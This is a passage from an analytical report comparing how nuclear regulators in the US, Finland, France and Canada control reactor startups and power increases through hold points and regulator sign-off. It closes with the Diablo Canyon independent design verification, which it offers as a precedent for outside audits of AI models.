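3. Wait until 96 hours after the project manager confirmed receiving it before going higher.

Entergy's own procedure added smaller steps. Operators could raise power by no more than 16 megawatts an hour and had to pause for four hours after every 40 megawatts. Engineers checked the gauges hourly throughout the ascent.

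Under the licence, the regulator's silence counted as consent after 96 hours. But that period began only when the project manager confirmed receipt, so the company could not start it just by sending an email.

The licence did not specify what would happen if the NRC objected during the wait. Entergy addressed this with a separate formal commitment not to go above a hold point if NRC staff found a safety concern. Such a commitment is weaker than a licence condition, although the NRC could have backed it with an order.

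By contrast, one part of the condition gave Entergy 90 days from the amendment to resolve the remaining uncertainties in its dryer analysis or return the reactor to its original power. Entergy would lose the extra output if it missed the deadline, so it had an incentive to finish the analysis. A waiting period alone would not have created that incentive.

Entergy also needed the NRC's approval to loosen its main limits, as PPL later did at Susquehanna. The whole condition would expire after inspections at three refuelling shutdowns, provided they revealed no unacceptable new fatigue damage.

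These conditions helped the NRC approve an uprate while some technical questions were still open. In a 2006 account of its uprate work, the NRC described using licence conditions to settle the last key issues in a review, and planned to consider such conditions earlier in future reviews. Approving an uprate this way is sensible if the missing evidence can only come from running the plant at higher power. But once the licence is issued and the modified plant is ready, NRC staff may find it harder to refuse the next step.

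### A limit reached twice

Entergy could not directly measure the stress on Vermont Yankee's steam dryer because the dryer had no instruments on it. In 2006, Quad Cities Unit 2 was the only operating US boiling-water reactor with an instrumented dryer. Engineers at Vermont Yankee instead used strain gauges to measure pressure swings in the steam pipes. One computer model converted those swings into loads on the dryer, and another converted the loads into stress in the metal. The engineers then compared that stress with a fatigue limit of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi).

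For day-to-day use, the company converted that stress limit into curves of allowable strain gauge readings at each frequency. Operators had to reduce power if readings reached the Level 1 curve, as at Susquehanna. The Level 2 curve was set at 80% of Level 1, and if readings reached it, operators had to stop raising power until an engineering evaluation justified continuing.

Before the uprate, Entergy had predicted low loads on the dryer and a significant margin below the fatigue limit. It began raising power on 4 March. The next day, at the first hold point, readings from one of the four steam pipes reached Level 2.

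*Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) records that Entergy kept the reactor at 105% while it investigated, and that NRC staff checked the data themselves and agreed that it could stay there. On 26 March the company submitted its evaluation. Using improved models and measuring equipment, it had calculated that stress in the dryer was still far below the fatigue limit. Entergy also raised the limit curves because the new analysis was less uncertain. On 31 March the staff told the company that they did not object to it raising power to 110%.

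Manoly (2006) describes a similar sequence in a second memo. The reactor passed 110% without trouble but reached the new Level 2 limit at 112.5% on 6 April, in the same steam pipe. Entergy submitted its evaluation on 20 April, and the staff replied the next day that they did not object to raising power to 115%. The 96-hour rule did not apply at 112.5% because that level was not one of the licence's three hold points.

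The two memos give these figures for the most heavily loaded part of the dryer:

| Stress, in psi | At 105% power | At 112.5% power |
|---|---|---|
| From sound waves in the steam lines | 2,321 | 2,688 |
| From the steam flow, calculated separately | 599 | 599 |
| Projected, if all four pipes reached the revised Level 1 curve | 9,866 | 9,514 |
| Fatigue limit | 13,600 | 13,600 |

The calculated stresses at 105% add up to about 21% of the fatigue limit. The gauges could still reach Level 2 because a peak at a single frequency could touch the curve, even if it contributed little to the total stress. Entergy had correctly predicted low stress, but not the signal in the pipes.

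Both times, Entergy responded by allowing higher peaks at the frequencies that had caused the stop. A limit that is raised whenever a plant reaches it offers little protection, but these changes can be defended because the fatigue limit itself stayed the same. Entergy changed only how it calculated dryer stress from pipe readings, for which it had better data than before the ascent. At 112.5% it also made one assumption more cautious, raising an allowance for error in its model from 15% to 25%.

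The defence depends on a model run by the company that wanted more power, so an outside check was especially useful at this point. NRC staff reviewed the calculations with consultants from Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research centre. They also compared the revised curves with measurements from Quad Cities Unit 2. Vermont Yankee's Level 1 limit was below the Quad Cities measurements in the high-frequency range but above them at some low frequencies. The staff committed to making sure that Entergy watched those low frequencies closely.

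The first memo wrongly describes the projected stress of 9,866 psi as about 40% below the fatigue limit, when it is about 27% below. The staff also had incomplete information, because Exelon had just found new cracks in the lower part of the Quad Cities Unit 2 dryer and did not yet know the cause. Entergy calculated that stress in the same area of its own dryer was below 1,000 psi, and the staff accepted that the cracks were no reason to stop at 105%.

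On 25 April, 52 days after the ascent began, the NRC cleared the last step to 120%. The reactor had spent about 41 of those days at the two Level 2 stops, mostly waiting for Entergy's analysis. The NRC accounted for six of them, five in March and one in April. At 105% power, the plant was producing 239 fewer megawatts of heat than its new licence allowed, equivalent to roughly 80 megawatts of electricity at a typical efficiency.

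In a letter to Massachusetts legislators who wanted a more independent assessment, the NRC (2006) wrote that it had "approved" the final step. Manoly's memos use the more cautious wording that the staff did not object. The agency replied every time, so Vermont Yankee never had to rely on its silence. But the wording would matter if staff were too busy to answer, because the licence allowed power to rise without a reply. The letter also reported more than 11,000 hours of technical review and 900 hours of engineering inspection for the uprate, so the short replies in April were based on extensive earlier work.

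### Browns Ferry, a decade later

The NRC used a similar approach at Browns Ferry, TVA's three-reactor plant in Alabama. In August 2017 it approved raising each unit's power by 14.3%, from 3,458 to 3,952 megawatts of heat (NRC, 2017). TVA had replaced the dryers with a much stronger design, according to Power Magazine.

TVA set out its suggested hold points in *Proposed Technical Specification Markups*, part of its application. Power would rise in steps of no more than 5% of the old limit, or about 173 megawatts. At each hold point, TVA would send the NRC its evaluation and wait until 96 hours after the agency confirmed receipt. The NRC could end the wait early by telling TVA that it had no objection, which would save time when the results were clearly good.

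Henderson (2018), in *Extended Power Uprate*, a report on Unit 3, confirms that the final licences included conditions on vibration during the ascent. TVA reported measurements at 3,630, 3,803 and 3,952 megawatts, which match the proposed steps. At full power, vibration at one valve reached 0.067 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, exceeding the lower warning limit (Level 2) of 0.058 g. But that limit could rise to 0.221 g if a resonance near 110 hertz was absent. An outsider can check an exception written into the limit more easily than an argument assembled after the reading.

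TVA's earlier plans show why a special condition was useful. TVA's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant (BFN)* (2005) reviews the original startup tests and explains which ones the company would repeat. It describes the dryer as a passive component that needed no test of its response to sudden disturbances. That was reasonable for sudden disturbances, but an operator can repeat every relevant startup test and still learn little about slow fatigue in a part those tests were not designed to examine.

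In practice, the hold points could look like ordinary regulator sign-off. In The News Courier's *NRC officials*, an official said of Unit 2 that TVA would send its information and "once we approve that, we'll allow them" to go to 100% power.

### Restarting after a troubled shutdown

At Davis-Besse, a pressurized-water reactor in Ohio, the NRC's doubts were about the company. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid in leaking coolant had corroded through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

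In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order that would have shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year, but then accepted the company's offer to stop in February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision.

After the discovery, the company agreed in a confirmatory action letter not to restart without NRC approval. In April 2002 the agency placed the plant under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for reactors shut down because of serious performance problems. A panel of regional and headquarters managers oversaw the inspections and kept a checklist of what the company had to fix before restart. The list covered the damaged lid and the management failures that had let the leak continue.

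The wider review was worthwhile because a restart decision based only on the new lid might have missed two problems that the company found during the shutdown. After an accident, debris could have blocked part of the emergency cooling system and damaged some of its pumps.

James Caldwell, the head of the NRC's regional office, approved the restart on 8 March 2004, about two years after workers found the damage. The NRC also ordered the company to bring in outside experts for annual assessments over the next five years. Unlike the holds at Vermont Yankee, this one had no time limit, and the plant would have stayed shut if the NRC had never answered.

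Palisades, in Michigan, needed permission for a different reason. Entergy closed the reactor in May 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it but later decided to restart it. NRC rules don't allow anyone to reload or run a reactor once its owner has certified that it has closed permanently and that its fuel has been removed. No company had brought a reactor in the United States back into service after such a certification.

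Holtec asked the NRC for an exemption and a set of licence changes. To oversee the restart, the agency created a panel and added a chapter to its inspection manual. Inspections in 2024 found signs of corrosion cracking in more than a thousand steam generator tubes, which separate the radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine, and Holtec had to repair them.

NRC staff approved the main requests in July 2025, and Palisades regained its operating status on 25 August. Holtec could then bring in fuel, but it still had to finish repairs and meet other licence requirements before startup. It had hoped to restart the reactor by the end of 2025 but missed that date. As at Vogtle, the NRC made its central decision before fuel loading, although at Palisades it also judged how well old equipment had survived years without use.

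### Startup approval at the Department of Energy

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which told the Department of Energy to create a pilot programme for test reactors outside its national laboratories. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality by 4 July 2026. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025. It authorizes these reactors under its own authority, so the companies do not need an NRC licence to test them, though they would need one to operate commercial power plants later.

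The department's established procedure for starting nuclear facilities, Order 425.1D, requires two reviews. The operator first reviews its own readiness and declares that it is prepared to start. A department team then does a separate review, interviewing staff, watching them work and examining equipment and procedures. The team separates the faults that the operator must correct before startup from those that can wait. The facility cannot start until a designated official, called the startup authorization authority, approves.

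On paper, requiring federal agreement is a stronger control than a notice at Vogtle. The main objection is that the department also promotes nuclear power. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because one agency was both promoting and regulating the industry, and gave the regulatory work to the new NRC. Under the pilot programme, the same department chooses the projects, works towards a presidential deadline and decides whether each reactor is safe to start.

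Defenders can reply that the department has decades of experience with research reactors, that its review teams are separate from the people running the project, and that small test reactors contain much less radioactive material than a large power plant. The NRC would also have to license later commercial versions. These are good reasons to accept a simpler process for a small reactor, but they do less to answer the objection about independence, because the reviewers and approving official still belong to a department with a public target to meet. Publishing the review team's findings before startup would help outsiders judge whether the deadline had affected the decision.

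### What triggers the stricter rule

| Case | Main reason for the extra control | Who could hold the reactor back | If that party stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont Yankee uprate | Dryer vibration was hard to predict | NRC staff | Power could rise 96 hours after confirmed receipt |
| Davis-Besse restart | The company had a poor safety record | Head of the NRC's regional office | The plant stayed shut |
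| Palisades restart | The licence no longer allowed operation, and the plant had been idle | NRC | The reactor could not be refuelled |
| Department of Energy pilot | New reactors outside NRC licensing | The department's startup official | The reactor stays off |

A new reactor design does not by itself trigger the stricter rule. Vogtle Unit 3 was the first reactor of its design in the United States, yet its licence relied on special tests and notices after fuel loading. The large uprates used a familiar kind of reactor, but dryers had already broken at Quad Cities in a way neither the company nor the NRC expected. The NRC's 2006 guidelines reflect the concern about unexpected effects. If a company wants to skip a test during an extended uprate, reviewers should ask whether higher power could introduce new physical effects and whether the company's computer models still apply.

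At Quad Cities and Davis-Besse, the extra control came after the damage. A regulator that waits for a failure avoids burdening companies that would have done well without supervision, but it doesn't protect the first plant to have the problem.

The design of the stricter rule should also depend on the reason for it. If a company has a record of poor decisions, someone else needs to decide, and a fixed waiting period is a weak substitute because the company can wait it out. If the company is competent but nobody can predict what will happen, a second approval helps less. Small steps, direct measurements and a limit that forces power back down are then more useful, because they produce evidence that neither the company nor the regulator had at the start.

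## Releasing each stage by regulator permission: Finland, France and Canada

In Finland, France and Canada, a company with fuel in its reactor needs the regulator's permission again before it starts a chain reaction, and again at set power levels. If the regulator doesn't answer, the company has to stay at its current stage. It can't proceed by giving notice, as Southern Nuclear did at Vogtle, or by waiting out a fixed period, as Entergy could at Vermont Yankee.

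The last power level that needed the regulator's permission was still below full power, at 60% for Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, 80% for Flamanville 3 in France and 35% for Darlington in Canada.

### Finland: Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3 is a 1,600-megawatt EPR, a European design of pressurized-water reactor. Its owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), ordered it in 2003 and expected to start commercial operation in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe's first EPR reaches criticality*. The Finnish government granted the operating licence in March 2019. But TVO still needed authorization from STUK, the country's nuclear regulator, before each new phase of commissioning, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared for fuel loading at Finnish EPR*.

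In the spring of 2020, before it had finished the tests, TVO asked STUK for permission to load fuel. Its application described how ready the company was and what work remained, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO seeks go-ahead for Olkiluoto EPR fuel loading*. STUK gave permission on 26 March 2021, and loading began the next day. STUK had verified TVO's readiness, according to Pohjolan Voima's *The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority has given a fuel loading permit* (2021), a stock exchange release from one of TVO's owners.

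TVO then repeated its hot tests with fuel in the reactor. On 8 December 2021 it applied to start the chain reaction and run low-power tests, and STUK agreed on 16 December. The tests included repeats on systems that TVO had modified. The permission listed open issues, so STUK planned a further check at the plant before startup, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared to start up OL3 reactor*. This check is useful because a regulator can accept a company's plan for an open issue and then find that nobody has carried it out.

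TVO also needed permission to go beyond 5, 30 and 60% power. When STUK approved startup, TVO expected regular electricity production to begin in June 2022, according to the European Nuclear Society's *STUK Has Granted TVO The Permission For Startup Olkiluoto-3*. It began in April 2023. Much of the delay came from the non-nuclear side of the plant, where TVO found cracks in the feedwater pumps in autumn 2022, after the reactor had reached full power.

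### France: Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, is also an EPR. The power company EDF began building it in 2007 and had fuel on site from 2020, according to ASN, the French nuclear regulator. In June 2021 EDF applied for the commissioning authorization it needed to load the fuel. ASN's five-member board signed the authorization on 7 May 2024.

ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) also set the rules for the rest of the startup. EDF could load fuel without a further agreement, but it first had to check that the plant was fit for loading. If it could correct a fault only with the core empty, it had to do so beforehand or justify leaving it. EDF then needed ASN's agreement three more times:

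- **Initial criticality.** EDF had to submit its test results, a report on fuel loading, and lists of temporary equipment, recent modifications and unfinished tests. It also had to list every fault it had not fully corrected in equipment important to safety, explain why each could wait, and give a deadline.
- **Above 25% power.** EDF had to show that the system that monitors and protects the core was working and that its settings were cautious enough. It also had to submit the results of the physics tests so far.
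- **Above 80% power.** EDF had to submit the results up to that level and a new list of uncorrected faults. It sent a first version after the tests at 60% and updated it after those at 80%, so the regulator could start reading before the reactor was ready to go higher.

EDF had to send ASN a progress report, with a list of tests that had revealed faults, at least weekly until the reactor first reached full power. It also had to inform the public and a local committee at least monthly. At Vogtle, by contrast, Southern Nuclear did not have to send the NRC a startup notice until power ascension was over.

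An agreement could also lapse. If a failure, such as a broken pump, put the startup in doubt after ASN had agreed to initial criticality, EDF had to report it promptly and say how it would fix it. If ASN told EDF that it considered the repair significant, EDF needed a new agreement. The same applied if EDF had to shut the reactor down after criticality to correct a fault found in testing. This rule addresses a risk of any advance permission, that the plant may change after the regulator has looked at it.

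The agreements are short. ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644* (2024), which allowed the first chain reaction, states that EDF's evidence was satisfactory and that spot checks during fuel loading and the pre-critical tests had revealed nothing to cast doubt on the reactor's fitness to start. It also states that ASN had analysed the significant events EDF reported and the corrective actions.

ASN became part of a new authority, ASNR, in January 2025. ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-006997* (2025), for 25% power, and *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025), for 80%, use nearly the same wording. None of the three decisions contains test results or discusses a disputed one, so an outsider learns little more from them than from Southern Nuclear's one-sentence notices. Unlike Southern Nuclear, however, EDF had to submit its evidence, and an official had to find it sufficient before power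 could rise.

Like the NRC's inspectors, the French regulator checked only a sample of the work, so requiring a signature does not by itself increase the amount of checking.

### Canada: Darlington 4

Ontario Power Generation (OPG) has rebuilt the four reactors at its Darlington plant, near Toronto, so that they can run for about 30 more years. It replaced major parts of each reactor, including the channels that hold the fuel. Because the core of a rebuilt reactor is largely new, OPG takes it through many of the stages of a first startup.

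Under CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments*, the reactor cannot pass any of four hold points without the regulator's approval:

1. Loading fuel.
2. Leaving the guaranteed shutdown state, in which operators have made a chain reaction impossible, for example by adding a neutron absorber.
3. Exceeding 1% power.
4. Exceeding 35% power.

Before each hold point, Ontario Power Generation submits completion assurance documents to show that it has finished the required work, and Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission staff make their recommendation.

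The commissioners delegated the removal of Darlington's hold points to one senior official, the executive vice-president and chief regulatory operations officer, rather than voting on each release themselves. They did this when they renewed the plant's licence in 2015, after public hearings with 283 intervenors (CNSC, *Summary Record of Proceedings and Decision*, 2015). Staff had to report on the project each year at a public meeting. The public could therefore argue about the whole project beforehand and review it afterwards, but had no hearing on whether a particular reactor was ready.

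The delegation allowed quick decisions. OPG asked on a Saturday to remove Unit 4's hold point 2, and Ramzi Jammal, the official with the delegated power, agreed the following Monday (Jammal, 2026, *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2*). The approval to exceed 35% power came on a Saturday.

The CNSC can also use a hold point to require additional measures. Before Unit 1 could exceed 35% power, CNSC staff required closer oversight of its return to service, and Jammal released the hold point only after staff were satisfied with OPG's measures (Jammal, in *Darlington NGS*). An NRC inspector at Vogtle with the same concern would have had to persuade the company or get senior officials to intervene.

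The release of hold point 3 at Unit 4 was less reassuring. CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (2026) says that OPG had postponed a "large number of items" that it should have finished by then. Over the weekend of 14 and 15 February, OPG was still sending requests to postpone work. One covered a batch of open items on several systems, apparently including the emergency coolant injection system. CNSC staff completed their assessment on Monday 16 February, and Jammal released the hold point the same day.

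Staff had concluded that the postponements did not appreciably increase the risk. They may have been right, and they had probably discussed many of the items before the emails arrived. But OPG had moved many of the items past hold point 4, the last point at which it needed the CNSC's permission to raise power. The CNSC could still have ordered a shutdown after that. Jammal asked OPG to report when it finished the items and to give firm dates for any left until after the refurbishment, and the CNSC opened an action item to track them.

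The same thing has happened next door, where OPG is building a new reactor. The CNSC let OPG move five commitments from the hold point for the building's foundation to the one for installing the reactor vessel. They included documents on earthquake resistance and containment design. Staff expected no added safety risk, but a hold point becomes a weaker check each time unfinished work is moved past it.

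### How long the permissions took

Delay is the main charge against regulator sign-off. The published requests and decisions show how long each company waited for an answer.

| Reactor and stage | Main evidence submitted | Who gave permission | Time from request to release | Problems or open items on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, fuel loading | Account of readiness and remaining work, then test results | STUK | About a year | Tests unfinished when TVO applied |
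| Olkiluoto 3, criticality | Hot test results, including repeats | STUK | 8 days | Open issues to check on site |
| Flamanville 3, commissioning | Full safety file and review of equipment quality | ASN's board | 35 months | Irregularities in relief valves, weak heat exchangers |
| Flamanville 3, criticality | Pre-critical results and list of uncorrected faults | Deputy director-general | 3 days | None that cast doubt on startup |
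| Flamanville 3, above 25% | Core tests and protection settings | Deputy director-general | 3 or 10 days | None that cast doubt on going higher |
| Flamanville 3, above 80% | Results up to 80% and list of uncorrected faults | Deputy director-general | 10 days | None that cast doubt on going higher |
| Darlington 4, fuel loading | Completion assurance document | Executive vice-president | 6 days | None named |
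| Darlington 4, leaving guaranteed shutdown | OPG's submission and supporting documents | Executive vice-president | 2 days | None named |
| Darlington 4, above 1% | Completion assurance document | Executive vice-president | 4 days | Large number of postponed items |
| Darlington 4, above 35% | Completion assurance document | Executive vice-president | 3 days | None named |

The regulator agreed to 25% power at Flamanville on 31 January 2025, three or ten days after the request, depending on which request counts. The decision cites a letter of 28 January, but ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) refers to a request of 21 January with additions on the 29th.

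Both long waits came before fuel loading, and neither company had a finished plant awaiting approval. In September 2020, about five months after applying, TVO delayed Olkiluoto 3's commissioning by almost a year. Enerdata's *Finland grants fuel loading permit for Olkiluoto-3 nuclear project* attributes this to slow testing, technical problems, extra maintenance and spare-parts problems. At Flamanville, EDF reported only on 24 April 2024 that it had met its own prerequisites for taking over the plant, and ASN authorized commissioning 13 days later.

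The regulator, ASN, had demanded some of EDF's preparatory work. After faults were found at the plant, ASN asked EDF in 2018 to review the quality of the reactor's equipment, which meant additional checks on the main items. Because the faults were real, it seems fairer to attribute most of the time this took to the equipment than to count it as regulatory delay, though EDF might have done less without the request.

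After fuel loading, the waits were short compared with everything else:

| Reactor | Period | Total days | Days with a request pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 | End of fuel loading to permission for criticality | 259 | 8 |
| Flamanville 3 | Commissioning authorization to full power | 586 | 16 to 23 |
| Darlington 4 | First request to last release | 197 | 15 |

Most of the remaining time went on tests and planned work, which a company would need under any system. Equipment problems also took time. TVO had expected to start Olkiluoto 3 in October 2021 but postponed the startup because the supplier needed longer to overhaul and inspect the turbine. That delay was about two months, while STUK took eight days to answer. At Flamanville, EDF shut the reactor down for much of the summer of 2025 to work on valves in the main cooling circuit.

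A fault at Darlington delayed Unit 4 for nearly as long as all four requests had. OPG took the unit offline on 12 April 2026, five weeks after the last release, because hydrogen appeared to be leaking into the generator's cooling water. It was still shut down on 24 April, according to CNSC's May edition of the *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2026).

Crews could keep testing at the existing power level while a request was pending, so those days were not all lost. According to CNSC's March edition of the *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2026), OPG was commissioning the turbine and repairing part of the shutdown cooling system while Unit 4 was below the 35% limit. EDF revised its request to exceed 80% after six days and added to it three days later, and ASNR agreed the next day. If EDF had been ready for full power from the first day, it would have lost about two days' worth of full output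 by staying at 80% for ten days.

However, counting the days between request and release underestimates the regulator's work. For fuel loading at Darlington Unit 2, the CNSC staff's assessment is dated 21 October 2019, two weeks before OPG's formal request (Jammal, in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*), so the request came near the end of the review. The figures also leave out the time company staff spent preparing documents and any tests a company rescheduled to suit the regulator.

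Unit 4 returned to full power 142 days ahead of schedule, according to QP Briefing, a news service covering Ontario politics. But OPG's planners knew about the hold points when they drew up that schedule, so finishing early doesn't prove that sign-off added no delay. The unit might have returned a few days sooner without the hold points.

Waiting for the regulator's signature after fuel loading took days, while construction, testing and repairs took months or years. The short waits depended on the regulator following the work closely beforehand and having someone available to decide. If a regulator had too few staff, the same hold points could cause long delays.

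### Who is responsible after the regulator agrees

Another objection is that permission at each stage blurs the company's responsibility. If the regulator accepts a test result that turns out to be wrong, the company can point to that acceptance. Its engineers may also start to ask whether the documents will satisfy the regulator instead of whether the plant is safe. And an official who approved 25% power may be slow to admit that the evidence was weak.

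Under the IAEA's commissioning standards, the operating company keeps the prime responsibility for safety throughout. When STUK allowed Olkiluoto 3 to start, Finland's economic affairs minister, Mika Lintilä, likewise said that TVO, as licence holder, was responsible for safety and that STUK's role was to supervise, NordenBladet reported.

That settles the legal question, but the objection is mostly about how people behave. Making the company commit itself before the regulator does is the better protection against careless checking.

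In France and Canada, the licensee also runs its own checks alongside the regulator's. An internal EDF commission decided whether the startup test results were acceptable, and ASN's rules required EDF to submit the commission's report on the tests before criticality. EDF sent it on 28 August 2024, two days before requesting permission. OPG has its own series of restart hold points in addition to the CNSC's. In January 2026, Unit 4 cleared the fifth of these together with the regulator's hold point 2, and the project team formally handed the unit back (OPG, 2026). Above 35% power, OPG has to confirm the remaining tests itself, as OPG (2020) explained when Unit 2 reached that stage.

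The postponed work at Unit 4 shows that responsibility can still be shared in practice. OPG judged that the items could wait, and the CNSC agreed in writing. If a postponed item later caused an accident, OPG would be responsible for the plant, but the CNSC would be investigating a decision it had endorsed. However, the CNSC's letter made the large number of postponements public, whereas Southern Nuclear's notices at Vogtle never disclosed the problems carried forward.

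### Whether one system is safer

No good evidence shows whether reactors start up more safely under regulator sign-off or under the American arrangement. Serious accidents during startup are so rare that a handful of uneventful startups can't show which is safer. The plants also differ, since Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 were their countries' first EPRs, Vogtle 3 was the first American reactor of its design, and Darlington 4 had already run for decades.

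Later breakdowns are also a poor guide to how well the hold points worked. The blog coldair, which is critical of OPG, calculated in August 2026 that Unit 4 had run on about half the days since its return, but could not explain why. The hydrogen leak in April and the cracked pumps at Olkiluoto 3 were on the non-nuclear side, and the regulator's hold points were not mainly meant to catch faults there.

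All ten decisions in the table above ended in release. This could mean the companies applied only when they were ready, the regulators raised their objections informally beforehand, or the regulators were too willing to agree. A researcher would need drafts, withdrawn requests and records of what changed between the first discussion and the formal application to distinguish between these explanations.

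A recent case at another Ontario plant gives some support for having an outsider check a company's evidence. In March 2025 a whistleblower told the CNSC that workers at Bruce B had incorrectly installed anchors for a temporary emergency water system. The records CNSC staff reviewed showed that workers had tightened the anchors correctly, and Bruce Power's engineers judged that a limited set of repairs would be enough. CNSC staff did not accept that judgment because steel plates hid the critical parts. In March 2026 the company removed more plates and found anchors that did not meet the requirements. It then withdrew its evaluation and extended the inspection to all roughly 580 anchors.

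The CNSC was right to reject the company's evaluation, but a whistleblower had told it where to look. A regulator deciding whether to release a hold point from the tightening records alone could easily have approved the work.

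## Bringing in an independent reviewer

A company and its regulator can both miss the same mistake, as happened at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC suspended the plant's low-power licence in 1981, then made the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), bring in outside engineers to check the design. Their review is the closest nuclear precedent for outside audits of AI models. The nuclear industry also runs its own reviews of plants that are about to start up.

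### The mirror-image error

The NRC issued Diablo Canyon Unit 1's low-power licence on 22 September 1981. Three days later, a PG&E engineer checking pipework for Unit 2 noticed a problem that also affected Unit 1. Managers reviewed it that Saturday, and on Sunday the plant superintendent told the NRC's resident inspector that PG&E would not load fuel yet.

The two reactor buildings are mirror images. In each one, pipes run through a ring-shaped space that also contains five heavy fan coolers. The coolers' weight affects how strongly each part of the ring would shake up and down in an earthquake. Engineers had apparently calculated the shaking correctly, but someone used the Unit 2 diagram to look up values for Unit 1. Some pipe supports were therefore stronger than necessary, and others might have been too weak. The pipes included those that inject emergency cooling water.

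The NRC had required all plants to review their pipework, and PG&E had already finished its review of Unit 1. That review compared the installed pipes with the drawings and the stress analysis, but it did not check that the analysis had used the right earthquake values.

The NRC had missed the error too. In the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Diablo Canyon* (1981), staff told the commissioners they had audited the plant's earthquake analysis unusually closely. They had checked the methods and some sample problems, but not whether engineers had picked the right value for each location. Harold Denton, the director of the reactor office, said finding one isolated mistake at that level of detail could take thousands of years of staff time.

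At the same briefing, another official said the reanalysis might turn out to be mostly paperwork, with very little change to the plant. But PG&E soon found more errors. The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* reported that NRC investigators found in October that the company's engineers had apparently underestimated the weight of some safety equipment. Inspectors also learned that PG&E had not applied federal quality assurance rules to its safety-related service contractors until late 1977 or early 1978. This was more worrying than any single miscalculation, because nobody could say which other parts of the design were sound.

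### What the NRC ordered

The NRC commissioners wrote in their *Order Suspending License* (19 November 1981) that they would not have issued the licence in September if they had known about these problems. Before PG&E could load fuel, an independent company had to verify the earthquake work that contractors had done before June 1978. The reviewers would examine quality controls, trace how design information had passed between PG&E and its contractors, and do sample calculations. They also needed criteria, set in advance, for enlarging the sample if they found errors.

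The NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), a staff letter of the same day, required a second phase of verification before the plant could go above 5% power. This phase covered contractors' other safety-related work, their later contracts and PG&E's own design work. Earlier that month, PG&E had written to the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, to complain that this wider review was out of proportion to the errors, according to a letter the NRC published.

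PG&E would propose the reviewers and their plan, and the NRC would approve both after the governor of California and the groups opposing the licence had 15 days to comment on each. Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the verification but dissented from the suspension, because PG&E had already promised in writing not to load fuel without the staff's agreement. He also objected to inviting comments from PG&E's opponents and thought the NRC should rely on its own expertise. His point is fair for earthquake calculations, but opponents have a strong incentive to look for ties between a reviewer and the company that a regulator might overlook.

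### The dispute over the first reviewer

PG&E had already hired a reviewer, the engineering firm R. L. Cloud Associates, under an oral contract in late September. The firm had done substantial work for PG&E before. At a meeting on 3 November, Denton asked how PG&E would preserve the review's independence. The company's outside lawyer, Bruce Norton, replied that PG&E did not have Cloud's report and that the NRC could see it first if it wanted.

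In fact, PG&E staff already had drafts. Cloud sent them three in all and received their comments before a version reached the NRC on 18 November. The NRC learned of this from two members of Congress, Morris Udall and Leon Panetta.

The NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982) drew on sworn testimony from 25 people. Norton testified to not having known about the drafts. Six PG&E employees at the meeting had known. Two of them recognized that Norton's statements were misleading but did not correct them, and one of these two had assumed that somebody else would.

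Some of PG&E's comments would have made the drafts less critical of the company. Its employees testified that they had only wanted to remove inaccuracies, and Cloud's staff said nobody had pressed them to accept the changes. It can be hard to tell a correction from an attempt to soften a report. For example, one draft stated that PG&E had apparently given equipment suppliers no design information for the building that takes in the plant's cooling water. The next page explained that PG&E had nothing to send, because the only relevant equipment there was a pump it had checked itself. A PG&E employee reasonably worried that someone would quote the first statement without the explanation, but addressing that worry would also have made the report more favourable to PG&E.

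The NRC's *Discussion of Phase I of the Diablo Canyon Report* (1982) records the commissioners' private discussion of the case on 5 February 1982. Investigators told them that the changes to the drafts appeared justified, except for two that were not very significant. In those two, Cloud's staff had not searched the records thoroughly enough, but the investigators did not think the firm had been trying to help PG&E.

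Commissioner John Ahearne argued that sharing drafts was standard practice among consultants and that the NRC had given little guidance on independence. Palladino thought Norton's false statement mattered even if it was an honest mistake, because it could have influenced the NRC's staff. The NRC later issued a notice of violation, which PG&E contested.

Nobody had properly defined "independent." Denton had said only that reviewers should not check work they had been involved in. PG&E's written contract called Cloud an independent contractor, but this meant only that the firm's staff were not PG&E employees. The contract also barred Cloud from disclosing information to third parties without PG&E's written permission. A PG&E executive testified that the clause was standard and did not apply to regulators, but a cautious consultant could have thought that it did.

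### Rules for the second attempt

The NRC then set out its criteria for choosing a reviewer. Palladino (1982), in *Criteria for Selection of Independent Auditor*, ranked competence as the most important factor. Reviewers should also be independent, meaning able to give an "objective, dispassionate technical judgement." Competence matters because an unbiased reviewer who can't follow an earthquake calculation will not find the mistakes in it. But putting it first also favours firms that have worked for nuclear companies and hope to do so again.

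On 4 March 1982 the NRC approved the plan for the first phase on condition that a different firm, Teledyne Engineering Services, manage it. The NRC required this because Cloud had previously worked for PG&E, according to the history reproduced in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 88-04-061* (1988). Cloud had a conflict of interest but was knowledgeable, and it stayed on as a subcontractor to review the seismic, structural and mechanical design. R. F. Reedy, Inc. reviewed quality assurance, and Stone and Webster joined for the second phase. Teledyne also had to decide whether to accept the work Cloud had already done.

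PG&E was still the reviewer's client. According to the NRC, an independent design verification differs from one of its own design inspections mainly in that the company hires the contractor and NRC staff evaluate the programme.

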